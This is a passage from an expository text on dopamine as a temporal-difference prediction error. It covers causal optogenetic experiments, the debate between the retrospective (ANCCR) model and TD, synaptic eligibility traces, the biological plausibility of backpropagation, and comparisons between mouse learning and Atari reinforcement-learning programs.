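A recording can show that a neuron's activity rises and falls with the TD error, but not what effect that activity has. In the 1997 experiment, the monkeys began to reach for the lever when the light came on over the same days of training that the dopamine burst moved to the light. The burst might have taught the monkeys that the light was valuable, as the hypothesis holds. It might instead have helped start the reach, or reflected learning that had already happened elsewhere in the brain.

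Careful measurements can make some of these alternatives less likely. Liebana and colleagues found that wheel movements contributed very little to the dopamine signal in the dorsolateral striatum, so in that task it was not simply a movement signal. But a signal can match the TD error perfectly and still have no effect on learning. To find out whether dopamine causes learning, an experimenter has to change the dopamine signal while keeping the cues and rewards the same.

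## Experiments that alter dopamine or the timing of rewards

In optogenetics, experimenters use a virus to give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein. Light from an optical fibre in the brain then makes those neurons fire, or stops them from firing if a different protein is used, whenever the experimenter chooses. Drugs that act on dopamine last too long to imitate a brief burst or dip in firing.

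Other researchers have changed the timing of rewards without manipulating neurons. Their results have started a dispute about whether temporal-difference (TD) learning describes how animals learn at all.

### Restoring blocked learning

*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) used Kamin's blocking design. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. Then, for four days, a flashing light came on with the sound. Rats normally learn little about the light in this design, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. In one group, the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for a second each time the sugar arrived.

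The next day the rats saw the light alone, with no sugar. On the first trial, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port than two control groups did. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, and the other had neurons that the stimulating light could not activate. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was not quite statistically significant.

TD learning predicts this result, because the artificial burst adds to an error that would otherwise be close to zero.

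Steinberg and colleagues also tried to prevent extinction. They replaced the sugar with plain water, or with nothing, and stimulated the neurons when dopamine would normally dip. The stimulated rats went to the port less than before, but more than the controls did. Some of the difference remained a day later, without further stimulation.

Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016) did the reverse in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, briefly silencing dopamine neurons at the time of reward. This had the same effects on learning as a natural negative error. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that brief changes in dopamine can cause learning, in the direction that TD predicts.

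These results are weaker evidence that the stimulation worked as an error. The rats in Steinberg's experiments would also poke their noses into a hole to get the stimulation, so it was rewarding in itself. A larger portion of food can restore blocked learning, and the stimulation might have done the same as an extra reward of another kind. To check whether the stimulation made the sugar more valuable, Steinberg and colleagues paired the stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which counts against this explanation.

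In the TD account, the burst at a cue is an error, but a burst that grows with the cue's value could instead be the prediction itself. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested these two possibilities in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*. Silencing the burst should weaken blocking if the burst carries the prediction, because the reward would then come as a surprise and the rat could learn about the added cue. If the burst is an error, silencing it should leave the prediction, and therefore blocking, intact. They concluded that the burst is an error.

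### Learning between neutral cues

In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues asked whether dopamine could help rats learn that one neutral event leads to another. Their rats first learned that cue A came before cue X, with no food involved. The experimenters then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Because A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about a cue added in this way, and they did learn little about a similar cue, D. On the trials with C, however, the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began.

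Next, the rats learned that X meant sugar pellets. They later searched the food cup more often in response to C than to D. Rats without the light-sensitive protein showed no such difference. C had never come before food, so the first group had apparently learned that C led to X, as animals do in sensory preconditioning.

Sharpe and colleagues used ten of the rats to test a simpler explanation, that the artificial burst just gave C a stored value. They devalued the pellets for five rats, which became ill straight after eating them. The other five ate the pellets about six hours after being ill. The first five then searched the cup less when C appeared. If C had only a stored value, their response to it should not have changed, for the same reason that a model-free learner keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

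In a second experiment, they silenced the neurons as one neutral cue changed to another, and the rats learned less about that pair than about a pair without silencing. So the effect does not depend only on adding an unnaturally strong signal.

In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the reward before the cue. Silencing dopamine neurons as the cue followed the reward prevented the animals from learning about the cue. Three experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned associations with and without reward. The rats associated the cues before the stimulation with the events that came next, but those cues did not gain value of their own.

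These results are a problem for the original hypothesis, in which dopamine signals only errors about reward, but less of a problem for the broader idea that dopamine signals prediction errors. The successor representation, for example, uses a TD rule to learn which situations follow which, and this would require an error signal whenever one neutral cue unexpectedly followed another.

### An error or a learning rate?

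In most learning rules, the change after each experience is an error multiplied by a learning rate. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, proposed that dopamine sets the rate. They tracked the face and body movements of mice learning for the first time that a cue came before a reward. How strongly a mouse's dopamine neurons responded to the first rewards was related to how its learned behaviour developed, but not to how a dopamine response to the cue developed.

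Coddington and colleagues also altered dopamine, using stimulation matched to the size of natural responses. Several of the effects did not fit value learning but did fit a simulated network that adjusts its policy directly, with dopamine setting the size of each adjustment.

The two accounts can predict opposite results when a response should weaken. Suppose the error is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the response weakens by 0.05. If extra dopamine adds 0.3 to the error, the response weakens by only 0.02. If it doubles the learning rate, the response weakens by 0.1. Responses weakened more slowly in Steinberg's rats when they received extra dopamine, as the error account predicts. This is evidence against the simplest version of the learning-rate account, but not necessarily against Coddington's network, which learns about actions rather than the value of cues.

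In *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople recorded dopamine in rats to test whether the signal depends on how fast the animal is learning. Animals learn faster when conditions keep changing. If dopamine carried the learning rate, or the reward prediction error multiplied by it, the same surprise should produce a larger signal in a rat that is learning quickly. The researchers found that dopamine reflected the error regardless of the rate. The brain could still use dopamine to change the learning rate in other tasks.

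### Artificial bursts and natural ones

Differences in the stimulation may explain part of the disagreement. Steinberg and colleagues chose settings known to work in anaesthetised animals and in tissue, and noted that the effects in awake animals still had to be measured. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledged that their stimulation lasted longer than the peak of a natural response, and that natural responses to neutral cues are weaker than responses to reward.

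*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that what rats learn about stimulation they give themselves also depends on its frequency, the number of pulses per second, so a result at one frequency may not hold at another. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, Dudman compared stimulation of natural strength with stronger stimulation and found that both could make animals seek reward when the stimulation coincided with the reward.

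Light also makes neurons that normally respond differently fire together. Which neurons respond depends on where the virus spread and how far the light reaches. Recordings suggest that dopamine neurons normally vary in how optimistic their reward predictions are and how far into the future those predictions extend, and stimulation overrides these differences. It can show that a burst is enough to cause learning, but not whether the brain normally uses these differences.

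### Looking back from a reward

A TD learner makes predictions and corrects them as events unfold. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed that animals also learn by looking back from an important event to what came before it, much as a person with food poisoning goes over recent meals. They named the model ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

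The learner first estimates how often the cue came before the reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

The model also subtracts how often the cue occurs anyway, since a cue that is always present comes before every reward without causing any. It then combines the backward and forward estimates and allows for other possible causes. In this model, dopamine controls the looking back, and a large dopamine response marks an event whose causes are worth learning.

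*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this model against TD in mice. In every 100 trials, 40 began with odour A, which led to water three times in four. Another 20 began with odour B, which never led to water, and 40 were blank. Once the mice had learned to lick after odour A, some began to get water without warning on three-quarters of the blank trials. For others, a third odour, C, came before the extra water. Psychologists call the first change contingency degradation, because odour A now makes less difference to the chance of reward.

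A simplified version of the retrospective calculation takes the share of rewards that follow odour A and subtracts the share of trials on which A occurs. At first, A comes before all 30 rewards and occurs on 40% of trials, so its link with reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With the extra water there are 60 rewards, and A comes before half of them, so the link falls to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The result is the same whether or not odour C announces the extra water.

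The forward estimate doesn't distinguish the two groups either. By Bayes' rule, the chance of water after odour A is 1 × 30/40 = 0.75 at first and 0.5 × 60/40 = 0.75 afterwards. Subtracting the overall chance of water on a trial leaves 0.45 at first and 0.15 in both groups afterwards.

In TD learning, the error when odour A arrives is the value of A minus the value of waiting just before it. Suppose water is worth 1 on arrival but only 0.4 when its odour comes on, because of the delay. Suppose also that not knowing when the next trial will start halves its value. If we ignore later trials, odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

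At first, the value of waiting is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, because odour A comes next on 40% of trials. Adding odour C, which is as common as A and worth as much, raises the value of waiting to 0.12. Unannounced water is worth more than either odour to a waiting mouse, because it arrives at once. Adding it instead of C contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15, which raises the value of waiting from 0.06 to 0.21.

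| Extra water | Retrospective link for A | TD error at A | Licking after A | Dopamine response to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.24 | High | High |
| Announced by odour C | 0.1 | 0.18 | No clear change | Fell somewhat |
| Unannounced | 0.1 | 0.09 | Fell | Fell more |

The mice's behaviour matched the TD column. Licking after odour A dropped when the extra water came without a signal, and recovered as soon as the extra water stopped. Licking did not drop when odour C signalled the extra water. Both groups got the same amount to drink, so a loss of thirst does not explain the drop in the first group.

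Qian and colleagues ran the full retrospective model with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the pattern. The hand calculation suggests that the model failed because it compares overall rates of events, which were nearly the same in the two groups.

Whether TD predicts this pattern depends on how it treats the time between trials. A version that gives that time no value predicts no change in either group, and one in which the mouse times the gap perfectly predicts a similar drop in both. Qian and colleagues' preferred version has two waiting states, one for early in the gap and one for when the next trial is due, and the mouse becomes steadily more confident that it is in the second. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking after odour B and gradually started again as the next trial approached, which supports this idea.

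One possible objection is that the modellers chose these waiting states to fit the task. Qian and colleagues partly answered this by using TD errors to train small neural networks that received only the odours and the water as input. The networks reproduced the mice's results and developed activity that resembled the two waiting states. But Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the training method was not biologically realistic.

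The retrospective model explained how dopamine responses changed in an earlier contingency experiment when a cue lost its special relation to one particular reward (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*). Qian and colleagues found that their TD model could explain those results too, so the results do not favour either model.

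### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

The group that proposed the retrospective model has since found a result that is hard to explain with TD. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone meant sugar water would come about a second later. They varied only the gap between trials. Mice with 60-second gaps had 50 trials a day, and mice with 600-second gaps had six.

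The mice with long gaps started licking at the tone after an average of 8.8 trials, compared with 94 for the others. Because the gaps were ten times as long, both groups needed about the same total training time.

| Gap between trials | Trials needed | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
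| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of 30 to 600 seconds between trials, removing nine out of ten trials did not slow the mice's learning. This rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials. Those mice needed more trials than predicted, but still fewer than any other group.

The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps and after 36 with 60-second gaps, in both cases well before the licking. The rule also held for punishment. Mice that received shocks three times as far apart learned to freeze at the warning tone after a third as many shocks.

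A fixed learning rate per trial cannot produce these numbers. Suppose a mouse starts licking when the tone's value reaches half its maximum. To reach that point in 94 trials, the value must rise on each trial by about 0.7% of its remaining gap to the maximum. At that rate, the value after nine trials would be only 6% of the maximum. Reaching half the maximum in nine trials takes a learning rate of about 7%, ten times as high.

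TD with waiting states produces some benefit from longer gaps. When rewards are frequent, waiting becomes valuable, so the tone is less of an improvement over waiting. But in the best-fitting version Burke and colleagues tried, mice with longer gaps should still have needed more total training time.

The retrospective model gives a reason for the exact proportion. The learner revises its estimate of how often the tone comes before reward only when a reward arrives, but it tracks the overall rates of tones and rewards all the time. Bayes' rule combines these quantities, so they should cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is an hour and a reward comes every minute, each reward is one of 60 and should change the estimate by about a sixtieth. If a reward comes every ten minutes, each should change it by about a sixth.

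According to this argument, learning depends on the time between rewards, not the time between tones. To separate the two, Burke and colleagues gave mice sugar after only half of the tones, with 60-second gaps. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as the mice that got sugar every time. They heard about as many tones before learning, 87 against 94, so leaving out half the rewards hardly slowed learning. When only one tone in ten brought sugar, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed with 600-second gaps. After learning, however, licking was weaker in the mice that got sugar only half the time.

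The results did not support several other explanations. Limiting mice with 60-second gaps to six trials a day did not speed up their learning, so the benefit of long gaps did not come from having few rewards or more nights of sleep per trial. Keeping these mice in the apparatus for almost an hour after their last trial made no clear difference. Extra tones during the long gaps did not slow learning.

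Giving the mice chocolate milk during the gaps slowed learning a little, to 12 trials. If every reward had counted equally, they would have needed about 27. The time since the last reward of the same kind therefore seems to matter most.

In ordinary TD learning, soon after a tone gains value, dopamine should start to dip when the sugar fails to arrive. In the mice that got sugar half the time, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, but the dip appeared only after about 107. Burke and colleagues allow that a modified TD model, which learns the timing of the reward later, might explain this delay.

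They also do not expect the spacing rule to cover every kind of learning. Their mice had to notice one easy tone and lick. Learning to tell apart two similar tones or make a difficult movement may depend on practice in a way this task doesn't.

The retrospective model also led to a correct prediction about dopamine ramps. In this model, animals keep shorter memories when events are frequent, and ramps appear when memory is short compared with the trial. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, played mice an eight-second tone whose pitch changed steadily as sugar delivery approached. Dopamine ramped up when the gaps between trials averaged 8 seconds but not when they averaged 55. The ramps appeared or disappeared on the first day after the average gap changed. TD models that produce ramps need a further assumption to explain why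 the gap before the trial matters.

### An experiment to separate the models

Each model has passed a test that the other failed. Qian and colleagues mainly tested what mice have learned by the end of training, while Burke and colleagues tested how fast mice learn, so a model could be right about what mice learn and wrong about how fast they learn it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the retrospective model adjusts its timescale to the task, which TD models with fixed settings do not, and suggest that TD models might benefit from the same flexibility.

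Burke and colleagues scaled a TD model's learning rate by the time between rewards. The model roughly fitted the licking, but it still needed more training time when rewards were further apart and did not match the final size of the dopamine responses. They also object that nothing in TD justifies this scaling, since TD updates its predictions at every moment, not only at rewards.

A stronger test would combine the two experiments. Experimenters could train new mice on Qian's task with extra water after odour C, and vary the delay between C and that water. If the water comes almost immediately after C, the mice get almost no warning of it, so TD with waiting states predicts a smaller dopamine response to odour A. In the worked example, raising the water's value at the onset of C from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the error at A from 0.18 to 0.12. The retrospective link for A stays at 0.1, because A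 still comes before half the rewards.

Other groups would learn the same task with every gap between trials ten times as long. If they needed as many trials as the groups with the original gaps, the spacing rule would not extend to this task. If they needed a tenth as many, modellers using TD would have to explain why learning took fewer trials. The modellers should fix one set of parameter values for all the groups before seeing the results, because both models have enough adjustable parameters to fit many of these findings one at a time.

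## How reward changes synapses, compared with how it changes network weights

A burst of dopamine can make an animal learn, but it reaches a great many synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Most of them played no part in earning the reward. For the animal to learn something useful, the right ones must become stronger or weaker. The same problem arises in an artificial network with its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next.

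This is the credit-assignment problem again, but inside the learner. A player who knows which move lost a game still has to change the connections that produced that move. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired artificial intelligence, describes credit assignment as most useful at the level of synapses, because learning changes them.

### The three-factor rule

One widely studied answer is that each synapse keeps a brief record of its own activity. When a signal arrives at a synapse and the receiving neuron is also active, the synapse gains an eligibility trace, which then fades. The trace does not change the synapse's strength by itself. The strength changes only if a further signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the trace has gone:

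change in weight = learning rate × eligibility trace × dopamine signal

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) call this a three-factor rule in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*. The first two factors are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, which together set the trace. The third is how far the dopamine signal rises above or falls below its usual level.

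Suppose one synapse has a trace of 0.9 and another has a trace of 0.1. The learning rate is 0.1, and an unexpected reward produces a dopamine signal of 0.5. The first synapse gains 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 and the second gains 0.005, so the same signal changes the first nine times as much. If an expected reward fails to arrive and the signal is −0.5, they lose 0.045 and 0.005 instead.

How long the trace should last depends on the task. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who grasps a bottle of milk on the third try. If each try takes a second, the milk comes right after the last one, and the trace fades to 37% of its strength every second, then the three tries have traces of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The successful movement gets most of the credit. If the trace takes ten seconds to fade that far, the traces are 0.82, 0.90 and 1, and the baby learns the two failures almost as well as the success.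 A trace that lasted a tenth of a second would vanish before a reward that came a second late. Theorists used such arguments to predict traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions, years before anyone had measured one in the brain regions most important for reward learning.

### A window of about a second

Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured this window in the nucleus accumbens. A dendritic spine is a tiny bump on a neuron's branch that receives a synapse, and larger spines tend to have stronger synapses.

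Yagishita's doctoral thesis describes the method. In slices of mouse brain, a laser released the chemical messenger glutamate at a single spine, imitating a signal from another neuron. An electrode then made the receiving neuron fire three impulses. This sequence ran ten times in a second, and a flash of light released dopamine from nearby fibres before, during or after that second. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 15 times.

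The spines grew most when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start of the activity. Dopamine that began a second before the activity, or five seconds after its start, made no clear difference. The published paper gives the window as 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start, though in the thesis only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second differed significantly from no dopamine. The activity lasted a full second, so dopamine worked best when it began during the activity, and the window closed about a second after the activity ended.

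Neighbouring spines did not grow, although the same dopamine reached them. According to the thesis, two chemical steps explain this. In the first, impulses in the neuron prime an enzyme, and dopamine arriving soon afterwards can then start a chain of reactions that would otherwise die out in the neuron's thin branches. This step also occurred in neighbouring spines. In the second, another enzyme became strongly active only in the spine that had received glutamate. The first step makes the change depend on when dopamine arrives, and the second limits it to the synapse that was in use.

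*A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* also reports evidence in mouse striatum of a trace that has no effect until dopamine arrives. Other brain regions use different chemicals and time windows. In experiments on the cortex that Gerstner and colleagues review, noradrenaline strengthened synapses if it came within about five seconds of the activity, while serotonin weakened them if it came within about two and a half. In the hippocampus, dopamine still had an effect after a minute. The brain evidently has several traces that fade at different rates, whereas a programmer usually gives a learning algorithm one trace with one rate.

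These experiments used slices of brain, not animals learning a task, so they do not show that animals depend on this window. The timing does fit Skinner's warning to dog trainers about delays of a second. It also fits a 1985 experiment, cited in the thesis, in which electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuit strongly reinforced a movement if the stimulation followed within a second. A rat that learns to avoid a taste because it fell ill an hour later must be using a slower mechanism.

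### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, asked whether Thorndike's law applies to brain activity itself. They recorded from the motor cortex of mice and arbitrarily chose two groups of two to four neurons each. A computer compared the groups' activity every half-second and played one of seven tones. When the first group became much more active and the second much less, the mouse heard the lowest tone, and a flash of light stimulated its dopamine neurons. The reverse pattern produced the highest tone and no stimulation. The two patterns were equally rare before training.

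Over four daily sessions, ten mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons began to produce the rewarded pattern more often. Six control mice, whose neurons did not respond to the light, showed no such change. The researchers found no sign that the stimulation had reinforced any visible movement, though they could not rule out very subtle ones.

Five of the ten mice came to prefer the rewarded pattern to its reverse. The other five, as a group, produced the rewarded pattern more often but did not prefer it to the reverse. In the first five, the activity of the neurons that controlled the tone increasingly rose and fell together in the combination that earned the reward, while the activity of other recorded neurons did not. Reward had apparently shaped the pattern of activity, much as a trainer shapes an animal's movement.

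Barto thinks this makes Klopf's idea of the pleasure-seeking neuron more plausible, though he allows for other explanations. However, the stimulated dopamine neurons were on the opposite side of the brain from the recorded cortex, and most of their fibres stay on their own side, so Athalye and colleagues think the important synapses were probably elsewhere, perhaps in the striatum. The result shows that reward can select a pattern of activity, but it doesn't show that each neuron in the pattern applies the law of effect to itself.

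### A circuit that takes a difference over time

The three-factor rule explains how a synapse could use a dopamine signal, but not how the brain calculates one. Some circuit has to subtract the past value from the present one to get the temporal-difference (TD) error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this circuit between the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons.

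Researchers first trained mice by presenting an odour and then, in place of a natural reward, stimulating dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens with light. Over many days, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come. Both responses were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Neurons in the nucleus accumbens with D1 dopamine receptors also became more active after the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled a learned value.

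Next, Campbell and colleagues stimulated the D1 neurons in mice without this training and recorded dopamine. The neurons' activity followed the stimulation, but dopamine jumped when steady stimulation began, settled slightly below its normal level while the stimulation continued, and dipped when it ended. When the stimulation grew gradually and then stopped, the dip was large. The researchers call the circuit hardwired because the mice had not learned these responses.

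They could describe the link between the D1 neurons and dopamine as a quick positive effect followed by a delayed negative one. At any moment, dopamine reflects the D1 neurons' present activity minus their activity shortly before. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the calculation for a value that switches on and then off is:

| Moment | Value now | Value just before | 0.9 × now − before |
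|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation begins | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stimulation continues | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Stimulation ends | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the circuit only detected change, the value in the middle row would be 0. It is slightly negative because dopamine stayed below normal, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. The balance between the positive and negative effects therefore sets the discount factor. Campbell and colleagues estimated it at 0.53 per second, close to the average that Masset and colleagues had found in dopamine neurons, though Sousa's recordings had suggested about 0.9. Researchers have yet to test whether this balance also makes an animal patient or impatient.

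The circuit also seems to matter for natural rewards. When the researchers temporarily silenced this part of the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour, the dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew much larger. The response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the prediction no longer reached the dopamine neurons.

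Exactly how the circuit works is unclear. D1 neurons inhibit the neurons they connect to, yet stimulating them made dopamine neurons fire within a tenth of a second, so they probably act partly by silencing other inhibitory neurons. The finding strongly supports the idea that the brain calculates something like a TD error. It does not explain why mice in Burke and colleagues' study needed a tenth as many trials to learn when rewards were ten times as far apart, because computing the error does not determine how much each error changes a synapse.

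### A separate correction for every weight

Most artificial networks are trained by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with a target, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. This requires exact information about every connection between that weight and the output.

Suppose an input of 1 feeds two middle units through weights of 1, so each unit has an activity of 1. The output is twice the first unit's activity minus the second unit's, which gives 1. If the target is 1.5, the output is too low by 0.5. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the weight of each unit's connection to the output, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the first unit's incoming weight and 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 for the second's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first incoming weight rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.95. The output becomes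 2.2 − 0.95 = 1.25, which halves the error.

If both weights had instead received the same signal of 0.5, with equal traces, both would have risen to 1.05. The output would have been 2.1 − 1.05 = 1.05, removing only a tenth of the error, because the second weight would have moved the wrong way.

A network can still learn from a single broadcast reward if its units vary their activity at random. The reward will tend to be higher when the second unit happens to be less active, and a trace that records this variation lets the reward lower the unit's weight. But the reward also depends on what every other unit did, so it takes many trials to separate out each unit's effect. Barto told Communications of the ACM that his group trained multilayer networks by reinforcement learning before backpropagation came out. He said he was very excited about it, "but backprop is much faster".

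Tesauro's backgammon program combined the two methods. It used TD learning to compute the error and backpropagation to turn that error into a correction for each weight. Programs that train language models with reward also use backpropagation to compute the corrections. In the striatum, experiments so far suggest that dopamine reaches many synapses and that their traces help determine which ones change. Similar reward errors can therefore change connections in very different ways, so even a close match between dopamine and the TD error is not evidence that the brain uses backpropagation.

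### Could a brain approximate backpropagation?

Many researchers doubt that a brain could literally carry out backpropagation. In the example, correcting the first weight required the strength of a later connection, which was 2. A synapse has no known way to read another synapse's strength. Neurons also mostly send impulses in one direction, so the error would need a separate route back, with connections of matching strengths.

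*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of alternatives, traces such objections to Francis Crick and adds others. The backward calculation cannot begin until the forward one has finished, and the network has to store all its activity in the meantime. To learn from a sequence, the network also has to go back over its state at every earlier step, whereas an animal has to keep acting while it learns.

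Some proposals relax the requirement that forward and backward connections match. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can learn even if the error travels back through fixed random connections. In the example, the backward connection might have a weight of 0.7 instead of 2. The early corrections are poor, but as the network learns, its forward connections tend to adjust in a way that makes the random feedback useful. The corrections are then similar to those of backpropagation, but not identical.

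Another idea is that feedback nudges the activity of neurons in earlier layers toward what it should have been. Each synapse could then learn from the difference this makes to its own neuron, without receiving a separate error signal. In several models, the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, compute this difference. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a 2025 model in which the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from nearby cells, computed in each neuron's dendrites, guides learning across several layers.

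Feedback could also work with dopamine. Gerstner and colleagues describe a proposal by Pieter Roelfsema and others in which feedback from the chosen action marks the neurons that contributed to it, and a broadcast reward signal then determines whether their synapses strengthen or weaken. This adds a fourth factor to the three-factor rule. The resulting learning can closely resemble backpropagation, but the demonstration applies to networks with a single middle layer that choose one output at a time.

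These models show only that a brain could do better than a plain broadcast. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for direct evidence that it does. They trained mice to control two intermingled groups of four or five cortical neurons, and chose how each group's activity affected the reward. This let them check whether the dendrites received teaching signals suited to each neuron's part in the task, and they reported that such signals exist. A uniform dopamine signal could not provide them. The finding would not single out backpropagation, though, because several other learning methods also give each neuron its own correction.

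## Animals and artificial agents compared on the same or similar tasks

Brains and artificial networks could change their connections in different ways and still learn equally fast or end up behaving alike. The direct way to test whether they do is to give an animal and a program the same task. A fair comparison would also match their sensory input, prior knowledge and amount of experience, but experimenters have rarely matched more than one or two of these.

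### Ten drops of water

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone for the night. The entrance corridor forked, and each branch forked again through six levels, making 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end had a port that gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds.

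All ten mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their first trips from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps between junctions. After about ten drops of water, they were making roughly a third as many wrong turns, and late in the night about 75% of their trips were perfect. A perfect trip requires six correct choices, each from three options, so a mouse choosing at random would manage it about once in 3^6 = 729 attempts. After the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees, three of the four mice they tested still went to the correct port first, so those three were not just following scent marks.

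Mice learn some other laboratory tasks far more slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the maze with a task, much like the one Liebana and colleagues used, in which a mouse turns a wheel according to where a light appears. Mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks, and perhaps 5,000 rewards, to learn this single two-way choice.

Counting only rewards exaggerates the difference, though. A mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, and ten drops take at least 13 minutes to collect because of the 90-second pauses, so it makes at least 450 decisions, and perhaps 2,000, by the tenth drop. Measured in decisions, the maze mice learned about 5 to 20 times faster than the wheel mice, not 500 times faster. The long gaps between drops may also have helped, since Burke and colleagues found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart.

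Rosenberg and colleagues compared the mice with simulated random walkers but not with a program that learns. A very simple program could learn the route from as few rewards as the mice did. It would keep a table with a value for every turn at every junction, use a learning rate of 1, and choose turns at random wherever all the values are 0. The first drop would raise the value of the last turn before the port, the next drop would raise the value of the turn before that, and after six drops the table would contain the whole route. But the program receives the number of each junction as input, while the mouse has to work out where it is in the dark from touch, smell and the memory of its own turns.

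At the end of their first long visit, most of the mice also walked straight home from a dead end, making six correct choices in a row, often by a different route from the one they had taken in. The program could not have done this, because it would have no stored values for getting home until it had done so at least once. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) used a maze that could change its layout. Its modelling suggests that much of the learning happened before the first reward, as the mice built a model of the maze, which is an example of Tolman's latent learning. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the regions that researchers usually credit with such abilities, could do it too, but they started learning later because they explored less efficiently.

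### Two hours of Atari

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a program that combined Watkins's Q-learning with a deep neural network and learned to play Atari video games from the screen. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, and DQN for about 38 days of game time.

Researchers then set a limit of 100,000 actions per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at 1.85 hours of play. Scores on this test usually run from 0 for random play to 1 for the human reference:

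(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, a program with a much larger network than DQN's. Its results are uneven, as its scores on five of the games show.

| Game | Random play | Human | BBF | BBF on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 85.8 | 7.1 |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 2,099 | 3.6 |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 733 | 0.97 |
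| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 3,946 | 0.45 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,173 | 0.14 |

The average for these five games is about 2.5, although BBF beat the human score in only two of them. Across all 26 games in the test, BBF beat the human score in 12, and EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, did so in 14.

To reduce the effect of games like Boxing, researchers often drop the top and bottom quarters of the results and average the rest. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) used this measure and got 0.84 for BBF and 0.96 for a new program that averages the predictions of five BBF-sized learners. They updated the networks only twice per action to save computing time. BBF does best with eight updates, so current methods can score higher than either figure.

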